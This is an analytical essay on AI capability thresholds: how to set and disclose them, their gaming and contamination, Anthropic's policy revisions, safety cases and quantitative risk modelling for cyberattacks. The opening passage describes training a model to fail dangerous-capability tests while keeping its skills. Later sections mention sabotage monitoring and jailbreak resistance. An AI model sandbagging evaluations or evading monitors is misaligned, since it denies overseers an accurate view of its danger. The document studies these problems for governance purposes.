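Suppose extra safeguards apply once a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer that knows the limit can stop training at 59%, or train the model to fail a few of the tasks while keeping the underlying skill. A state that has signed a treaty with the same limit could do this at a national laboratory too. Stopping just below a threshold can be legitimate, since thresholds are meant to make developers hold back. But a test score is a rough proxy for danger, and a model that scores 59% may be just as dangerous as one that scores 61%.

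Test questions can also leak into training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so if someone posts the questions and answers online, later models may memorise them. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a biology test without having seen them, and 40% of the questions have leaked. The model gets all the leaked questions right and half of the others, so it scores 70% and looks more dangerous than it is. Evaluators can then no longer distinguish a dangerous model from one that has memorised the test, and a developer can dismiss any alarming score as contamination. A developer could also use the leaked questions to train a model to answer them wrongly.

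At least one developer's preliminary tests for biological threats include questions that anyone can read. Stelling and colleagues quote its framework, which lists LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio, two open-source sets of biology questions.

Gaming and contamination are reasons to keep a test secret, but they are not information hazards in the usual sense, because they teach nobody how to cause harm unless the test's answers describe a dangerous procedure. They also require a different kind of secrecy, because an evaluator has to hide the test from developers, who would be on almost any list of trusted recipients. A developer that writes its own tests can't hide them from itself, so these problems justify outside evaluators in withholding some of their questions, but they don't justify a company in hiding from the public how it derived its thresholds. The secrecy can also be temporary, because an evaluator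 can write new questions and publish the old ones.

A developer who knows a technique for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities could train the model to resist it without removing those abilities, and an attacker could use the same technique to get the model's help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

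### Principles from biotechnology

Lewis and colleagues reject a simple choice between openness and secrecy, because the same information can be dangerous in the hands of one reader and harmless in the hands of another. They propose three principles:

- Predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information before starting it.
- Estimate how much the information would help good and bad actors.
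- Disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

A company that followed the principle of prediction would decide who should receive a derivation, and what to leave out, before commissioning it. Waiting is risky because a public argument about whether to release something also draws attention to it.

Lewis and colleagues consider the worst plausible outcome when weighing how much disclosure would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. They lean towards at least limited disclosure of a new botulinum toxin, because they think it is more likely to be used for terrorism than to cause a global catastrophe. They set a higher bar for disclosing research on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, because a similar change to smallpox could threaten civilisation. By the same reasoning, a company could publish more about how it derived its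 threshold for ransomware than its threshold for pandemics.

A journal or company can disclose only part of a finding, for example by checking who is requesting the information or by publishing a result without explaining how someone could misuse it. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University discusses Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict only the most dangerous biological data and leave the rest open. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI models help novices with computer-based biology, reports aggregated results and omits operational detail. It argues that concealing the results would have hidden a fast-changing risk from the people who design safeguards. This compromise is easier for a trial than for the derivation of a threshold, because readers can learn how much the novices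 improved without learning what they did, while a ranking of attack stages is dangerous even in summary.

Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. They also consider it very valuable to learn how large a hazard is. That is a good reason to calculate a threshold even if only a small group will see the result.

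### Esvelt's argument against looking

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that some information is too dangerous to produce at all. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he argues that many people can already assemble a virus from synthetic DNA but do not know which viruses could cause a pandemic. If a laboratory identified one and its genetic sequence was public, more than 1,000 people could assemble it. One person with a list of such viruses could start several pandemics at once, and the viruses could spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines. Esvelt proposes a pandemic test-ban treaty to delay such attacks.

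Even information that experts consider obvious can be dangerous to publicise. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses a team that assembled horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible because other scientists had built much larger genomes. Most people would not have made the connection to dangerous viruses, but news articles explained it in detail. Esvelt follows his own advice by giving no citations when he mentions that the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions are available online.

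Esvelt does not want secrecy for everything. He and his colleagues published a method for gene drives, which spread engineered changes through wild populations, after outside experts agreed that the technology would be difficult to misuse. Gene drives spread slowly, are easy to detect, and can be overwritten by a later gene drive. A derivation of a pandemic threshold might help someone cause harm with none of these features.

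A derivation is most like Esvelt's list of viruses when it identifies a particular agent or pathway that would work, and less like it when it only estimates how much a model with a given test score would raise a novice's chances of success, because the novice still has to find a pathway.

Esvelt's argument also counts against some private calculations. If identifying a pandemic virus is too dangerous, a company should not do it even in private, because an employee could leak the result or a spy could steal it. The company could instead use rough ranges for broad classes of attack, without establishing which agent would work. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises people who find weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, because demonstrating a threat can make the information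 hazard worse. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* also rejects creating a pandemic risk to show that the risk exists, although it calls for more transparency in how such experiments are reviewed.

Some scientists doubt that anyone can prepare for new viruses without experiments. The interviewer in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, discussing Esvelt's view, is very sceptical that researchers can be confident about a new virus without animal experiments, even if it comes from a known family. Without them, vaccine developers could therefore prepare for the wrong threat.

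Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he sees few plausible futures in which people never learn how to build agents that would bring down today's civilisation. On this view, restriction can only delay that knowledge, but the delay is worthwhile if governments and companies use it to build defences. One such defence is universal screening of DNA orders, which the Geneva paper estimates could reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold.

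### When any one of many can publish

Several organisations may hold the same dangerous finding, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if everyone has good intentions. Each organisation estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm, and the most optimistic one can publish even if all the others decide against it.

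If each of N organisations has a probability p of mistaking a harmful publication for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose publishing a derivation would do one unit of net harm, and the organisations' estimates follow a normal distribution around the true value with a standard deviation of one unit. A single organisation then has a 16% chance of concluding that publication would help. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four organisations and 82% with ten.

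Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a company can release withheld information later but cannot take back what it has published. This is a good reason to hesitate when the risks are unclear, though defenders cannot recover the time they lose while the company decides.

The simplest remedy is for each organisation to require stronger evidence than it would if deciding alone. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four organisations should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least one unit, whereas a single organisation should act on any positive estimate. The organisations could also decide by majority vote. In the example above, the chance that at least one of five evaluators publishes is 58%, but the chance that a majority wants to is only 3%. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review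 boards with members from their safety and security teams, which would at least prevent one researcher from deciding for the company.

The curse also works in reverse when several parties each have a veto. Suppose publication would do one unit of net good, but the developer, its auditor and three government agencies must all agree. With the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A trusted circle with many vetoes will therefore keep too much secret, even without counting the commercial reasons a company may have to object.

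Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Many people who acted against the wishes of their peers now look right, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people outside the small group with access to the papers. A vote on thresholds among evaluators would likewise leave out everyone else who bears the risk.

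The unilateralist's curse is a weaker argument for restriction when few people hold the information or when they make similar mistakes. Ten evaluators who have read the same research and consulted the same experts will tend to make the same errors. If only one company and a government agency hold a derivation, few people could publish it. Restricting the company's copy would hardly reduce the number of people who could publish an estimate that any academic could make from public data.

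### A break-even calculation

The costs and benefits of publication can be compared in expected deaths. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that publishing a derivation leads to an extra 0.001 attempted attacks a year, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of killing a million people. Publication then costs 10 expected deaths a year:

0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10

Suppose also that without publication there would be 1,000 expected deaths a year from such attacks. If publication helps defenders reduce that figure by 1%, it saves 10 expected deaths a year and breaks even. With a larger reduction, publication saves lives. Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result:

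| Inputs | Added expected deaths a year | Baseline expected deaths a year | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Added attempts have a 0.1% chance of success | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 extra attempts a year | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Lower baseline | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.01 extra attempts a year and lower baseline | 100 | 100 | 100% |

In the last row, publication would have to prevent every death in the baseline to justify itself.

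The example assumes that the only effect of publication on attacks is to attract more attackers. But a derivation that identifies the hardest step would also help people who were going to attack anyway. The baseline of 1,000 expected deaths a year could come from 0.1 attempts a year with the same 1% chance of success. If publication raised that chance to 1.1% for everyone and still added 0.001 attempts a year, it would add about 111 expected deaths a year instead of 10. Defenders would then have to prevent about 11% of the baseline deaths to offset the increase.

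Nobody has measured these inputs. An extra 0.001 attempts a year is one extra attempt every thousand years, which no historical record could reveal. The benefit is just as hard to observe, because it depends on what defenders would have done without the publication. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes people state their estimates of these inputs. Two people can agree on every formula and still disagree about whether to publish, because one thinks publicity inspires ten times as many attackers as the other does.

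It also shows why the alternative to publication matters. Suppose that sharing the derivation privately with selected defenders would already reduce the baseline by 0.9%. Publication would then reduce it by only another 0.1%, preventing one more expected death a year while causing 10, so restriction would clearly be better. But if private sharing achieved only a 0.1% reduction, publication would prevent nine more expected deaths a year than private sharing, which would nearly offset the 10 it caused.

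The case for restriction is stronger when someone can list the defenders who need the information. This matters more than whether defenders outnumber attackers, as supporters of publication often say they do. In biology, a relatively small number of DNA suppliers, vaccine developers and health agencies could act on a ranking of attack stages. Even there, a list can have gaps. Esvelt wrote in 2018 that companies outside the industry's main screening consortium had about 20% of the DNA synthesis market. In cybersecurity, the defenders include every hospital, every utility and every volunteer who maintains widely used software. No government could brief all of them and still keep the information from criminals, so restriction sacrifices more of the defensive benefit than it does in biology.

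### Mistakes inside a small group

A small group is less likely than a large one to notice a mistake in a derivation. Suppose each expert who reads it has a 10% chance of spotting a serious mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 41% with five readers and more than 99% with 50. The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse, so adding readers also makes it more likely that someone will publish the derivation.

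In biology, withholding details has allowed an overestimate of danger to persist. Researchers who described a new botulinum toxin kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because they believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Other laboratories later obtained the bacterium that produces the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can also get in the way of assessing a risk. An AI company that overestimates its model's danger could similarly impose needless restrictions for years.

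Mistakes are likely because the tests behind a threshold rest on assumptions that are difficult to defend. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists several, including that the threat model covers every important path to harm, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. It argues that many cannot currently be well justified. Regulators should therefore require companies to state their assumptions openly, and to halt development if they cannot adequately justify them.

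A company could publish many of these assumptions without the derivation. For example, it could disclose how many hours its testers spent trying to bring out a dangerous ability, how skilled they were and how many attackers it assumed, but leave out the stages of the attack. Outside experts could object that the testers had too little time or that the number of attackers was too low, but they could not tell whether the company had overlooked a pathway.

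## The case against relying on a calculated threshold

Some critics would object to relying on a single calculated threshold to decide when a model needs safeguards, even if everyone accepted the arithmetic behind it. Staff at the company or government using the threshold may become less careful with models below it, find reasons to think that a new model has not reached it, and keep using the same threshold after circumstances have changed. These problems can arise whether or not the threshold is published.

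### Just below the line

The risk from a model usually grows gradually with its abilities, but safeguards that depend on a threshold take effect all at once. Suppose each point on a hacking test adds $10 million a year to expected losses, and a company introduces safeguards that prevent 90% of those losses once a model scores 60. A model that scores 61 then adds $61 million a year, while a model that scores 59, released without the safeguards, adds $590 million, almost ten times as much.

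Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, shows how small the difference between crossing a threshold and not crossing it can be. In August 2026 the company reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. That may be the correct reading of the rule, but an acceleration of 1.97 carries almost all of the danger of a factor of 2.

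Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in a personal post that there is a wide "grey zone" where the line should be. In May 2025 the company activated a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that would be early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

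A threshold can be useful even when risk rises gradually. The danger of drink-driving rises with each glass, but countries still set legal alcohol limits because police officers need a rule they can apply. Drivers can learn from the limit when the police will act, but not how much they can safely drink. A capability threshold could work the same way if the company also took precautions below it.

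### When a threshold becomes a target

The more a company stands to lose if a model crosses a threshold, the more its staff gain by concluding that the model has not crossed it. People in the field call one version of this "goodharting", which means satisfying the letter of a rule while neglecting its purpose.

Anthropic's earlier policy would have required the company to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers once its models reached the next thresholds for weapons and AI research. Its leadership thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable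 decisions as a result, though he is judging his own employer.

Pressure to score below a threshold can bias an evaluation without anyone lying. If evaluators can run a test in five defensible ways, and each independently has a 30% chance of putting a dangerous model below the threshold, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. A team that hopes for a low score can choose that version and sincerely defend it.

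In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case", identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so less depended on the disputed judgement. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set this threshold with one that omitted it.

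A secret threshold would create the same pressure, because employees would still know the consequences of crossing it. Outsiders also could not ask why the company had chosen one version of a test over another.

Burdensome thresholds have nevertheless done some good. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) on questions about chemical and biological weapons. The policy required robust protection, which was largely why researchers prioritized filters that block such requests. Other teams then had to make the filters cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky believes this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The security goals for the next level seemed out of reach, and work on them lacked the same urgency.

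### Why a threshold has to move

The level of capability that would cause a catastrophe depends on how well society can defend itself. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), which the Carnegie Endowment published shortly before Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time, gives fraud as an example. If criminals start using AI to commit fraud on a large scale, banks may respond to the early cases with better detection, possibly using AI themselves, and prevent most of the damage.

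Better defences should raise a threshold. Suppose a company will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a successful biological attack, and calculates how capable a model must be to add that much risk. If DNA suppliers then introduce screening that stops nine in ten of these attacks, a model could give attackers ten times as much help before the added risk reached the same limit. If the screening later stopped working, the company would have to lower the threshold again.

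The right level also depends on who can use the model. A company might safely give a few hundred vetted security researchers a hacking tool that it could not safely release to the public. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after its release. A risk threshold could account for that use directly, but the Forum considers risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement", partly because AI may fail in unprecedented ways and the effects of AI and society on each other are difficult to model.

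Developers also move thresholds because their first definitions turn out to be unclear or mistaken. Anthropic has defined its threshold for AI research in five ways in less than two years:

| Date | Change to the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits the threshold in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
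| February 2026 | It replaces both with one: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year |
| April 2026 | It specifies that the pace of progress in AI capabilities must double, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | It excludes cases where progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be |

Anthropic describes the April revision as mostly a clarification and acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind has also revised its thresholds. For example, version 3.1 of its framework added a lower tier for weapons.

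A company that learns more about a danger should correct its threshold, but outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse, since a company whose models are close to a threshold has the strongest motive to redefine it. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt on their own. Reaching it would now prompt further tests rather than automatically trigger stricter safeguards, because the company had decided that this level of ability did not require them. Anthropic may well have been right, but readers could have judged the change more easily if they had seen the original derivation and known which assumption had changed. The need to revise thresholds is thus also a reason to publish the reasoning behind them.

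### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic acted on several of these objections in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the earlier policy. The two researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that Anthropic had dropped:

- the implied promise to pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable;
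- the description of safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities;
- the promise of an affirmative case once models could automate entry-level research;
- the commitment to protect model weights from state-level attackers, which became a recommendation for the whole industry;
- radiological and nuclear risks as a category.

The company kept its ASL-3 protections and still lists capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer commits it to pausing until it has stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the promise to pause was always conditional. The original policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended the exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

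Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

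The company now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover all its released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports considered. Each report describes the threat models, test results and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company may argue that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report.

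Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in these reports because it no longer faces an extreme penalty for concluding that a risk is high. Williams and Freund partly agree. They reason that if the company had kept its promise and relied on the exception, it would have been tempted to understate its own contribution to the danger. But they also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies a release would attract less attention. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals. On balance, they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise they doubt it would have kept.

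They also object that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress. The company now publishes a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. This is more specific and easier to check than "adequate safeguards", but Anthropic itself made the comparison that showed it had succeeded.

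The new policy faced a harder test on 10 November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. For this threshold, the policy now lists plans that include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its announcement. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes an earlier filing that mentioned a possible further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

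Anthropic had activated part of the policy by 19 November, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll adds that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

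Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold soon after removing the most burdensome consequence of doing so, which fits Karnofsky's prediction. But the declaration was easier to make because it required less of Anthropic, and a policy that makes companies candid about danger must still make them respond to it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in the setting where people will use it. A company might start with the claim that releasing a model to the public will not make ransomware attacks on hospitals significantly more likely, then break it into smaller claims about what the model can do, how well it resists jailbreaks and how securely the company stores its weights. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately. They might accept the case for giving the model to hospital security teams but reject the case for a public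 release, a distinction they could not make with a single capability threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from its thresholds. It now recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For sabotage by misaligned models, Anthropic expects the argument to change as models improve. At first, a company may mainly need to show that a model can't commit serious sabotage unnoticed. Later, the company would also have to restrict and monitor the model, and present evidence that it has no tendency to deceive people.

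Someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge. The words "significantly more likely" also imply an unstated threshold. If a reviewer would accept a 1% increase in attacks but reject a 20% increase, the threshold is somewhere between the two, and the company doesn't know where. Karnofsky adds that a safety case is meant to show that a company has met a standard, whereas a Risk Report can describe the risk, however high it is. A company therefore has more reason to play down unwelcome evidence in a safety case.

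### Earlier warnings and harder tests

Another response to the faults of a single threshold is to use several. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something catastrophic. To attack a power company without human help, for example, a model might have to find a flaw in the company's software, write a program that exploits it, and move through the network without being detected. Each new skill would bring the model closer to being able to cause a catastrophe and could trigger another safeguard.

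Splitting the safeguards across several smaller steps gives a company less reason to dispute each one. If a single threshold triggers safeguards that cost $500 million, the company can save the whole amount by successfully arguing that its model falls below the threshold. With five steps at $100 million each, winning one dispute saves only $100 million, and a mistake at one step leaves the safeguards at the other four in place.

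Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants developers to tell government AI institutes as soon as they discover that a model has skills needed for an attack, before the model's release. The institutes would alert one another and handle the information more secretly as models came closer to the dangerous capability, classifying it if necessary. Some secrecy would probably be unavoidable, because a detailed list of these skills resembles a ranking of the obstacles to an attack. The method also depends on the list being right, since a model that could reach the dangerous capability by another route might trigger none of the warnings.

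Karnofsky keeps a single threshold for each danger but ties it to a much more demanding test. He calls a capability a "tripwire" if it could pose a serious catastrophic risk and should therefore trigger strong, possibly costly safeguards. A good tripwire needs a plausible threat model, a danger that is difficult to guard against and a capability that may arrive fairly soon. He looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion. He and his collaborators made only rough estimates of the damage, and he expects judgement to remain important.

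He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run in practice. For biological weapons, amateurs with access to a model would attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, and evaluators would compare their results with those of a group that had no model. For cyberattacks, experts like those a moderately resourced state employs would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part, then tell them how they got in.

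Evaluators would not have to run these tests every time. They could use an easier test of a skill that the hard one requires, such as answering basic laboratory questions. A model that fails the easy test would almost certainly fail the hard one. A model that passes the hard test might still be unable to help with a real attack, but evaluators would have no practical way to show this. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume the danger may well be real and act accordingly. The decision to act would depend more on whether evaluators still have evidence that the model is safe than on a precise estimate of how much harm it would do.

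A limit test could be slow and expensive, and a company might release its next model before the results were ready. A clearer signal also doesn't guarantee that the company will respond. In 2024, Karnofsky presented tripwires as part of a commitment to delay development or deployment if the necessary safeguards were not in place. But in his 2026 post, he opposed committing a company in advance to pausing unilaterally.

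### The unstated threshold

A developer that rejects stated thresholds still has to decide which models to release. If it releases one model and holds back a more dangerous one, it has set an unwritten threshold somewhere between them.

If a company doesn't write down how much harm it will accept, its limit can shift without anyone noticing. A company might refuse in January to release a model that it expects to add $300 million a year to losses from cyberattacks, then in June, with a rival about to launch a competing product, release one that it expects to add $400 million. If it had set a limit of $250 million in advance, its staff would have known that the June release exceeded it. Without a limit, managers could defend both decisions and might sincerely believe that they had been consistent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures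 may become more ad hoc, making it difficult to weigh benefits against risks.

Defenders of case-by-case judgement can reply that the June model might have had greater benefits, or that the company might have released it only to vetted customers. Such differences are a good reason not to judge every release by one number. But a company can write down a rule with several conditions, such as one limit for public releases and a higher one for vetted customers, and explain any departure from it.

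Even Anthropic's current policy relies on a threshold for some of its most important promises. The company counts a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for AI research. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, and its two remaining promises to delay apply only once it has developed such a model or is about to. Because Anthropic based its November announcement on future models, it is unclear whether any of these promises apply now.

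## Whether catastrophic thresholds can be calculated

Researchers have publicly tried to calculate how capable an AI model must be before it adds an intolerable amount of harm. They have a method and some rough figures for cyberattacks, but too little data to use the same method for biological attacks. The available numbers for biological attacks therefore come mainly from forecasters and from trials with volunteers.

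*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, traces the method to a few recent publications. The fullest description is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, the organisation that scored companies' safety frameworks.

### From a test score to expected harm

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
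2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose a test of AI ability that is relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given test score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly harm.

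The last step uses the usual formula for expected harm, which multiplies the attempts in a year (N) by the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h):

Expected harm = N × P × h

If an attack needs several steps, P is the chance of completing the first step, multiplied by the chance of completing each later one once the attacker has got that far. The harm that AI adds is the difference between two such calculations, summed over all the scenarios:

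Added harm = sum of [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year. Each attempt requires three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and each successful attack costs $2 million. One attempt in eight succeeds, so the expected harm is $250 million a year. An AI model then raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the chance of completing one of the steps to 80%. One attempt in five now succeeds, and the expected harm rises to $480 million a year, so the model has added $230 million.

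Linking these changes to a test score is the difficult part. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty and fails most harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a particular kind of criminal group would be to complete a step with that model's help. Their estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give a curve relating test score to chance of success. A regulator with a limit on added harm could use the curves to find the capability threshold, which is the score at which total added harm reaches that limit.

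Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a range of possible yearly harm.

The method depends on expert judgement because nobody has data that directly link test scores to real attacks. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

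To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that experts can correct estimates of today's attacks, but much weaker evidence that they can predict the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

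*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI ability with Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because even one scenario required about 50 estimates from each person in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

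With the best models of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which excluded some of the very large losses that raise an average. Murray and colleagues think both contributed, so part of the apparent benefit to defenders is an artefact of the method.

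The team ran the ransomware scenario with both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the numbers are multiplied together, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times larger. The risk estimates for the eight scenarios without a human panel could therefore be far too low.

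The humans also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and the effects of more capable models. One was supposed to adjust a baseline but apparently overlooked it, and gave a figure a third as large.

Other limitations come from the tests. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, even though the phishing scenario had the largest increase from current models. A curve based on Cybench also can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55–60% of Cybench in autumn 2025, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected it as a measure because scores had reached about 93%.

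Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, and the exercise succeeded in that respect. It suggests that better counts of attackers and losses would help more than further debate about the chance that an attacker completes each step.

### From $500 billion to 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues went further and compared an estimate of added harm with a limit. They started with a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimated how much each would grow if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

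For ransomware attacks on large organisations, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. The model adds 10% more attempts, 60% of the extra attempts succeed, and each success costs $4 million:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The table combines their ten types of attack into five groups.

| Type of attack | Harm a year without AI | Added harm with public access |
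|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against smaller companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large organisations | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or at national scale | $30 billion | About $0.01 billion |
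| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

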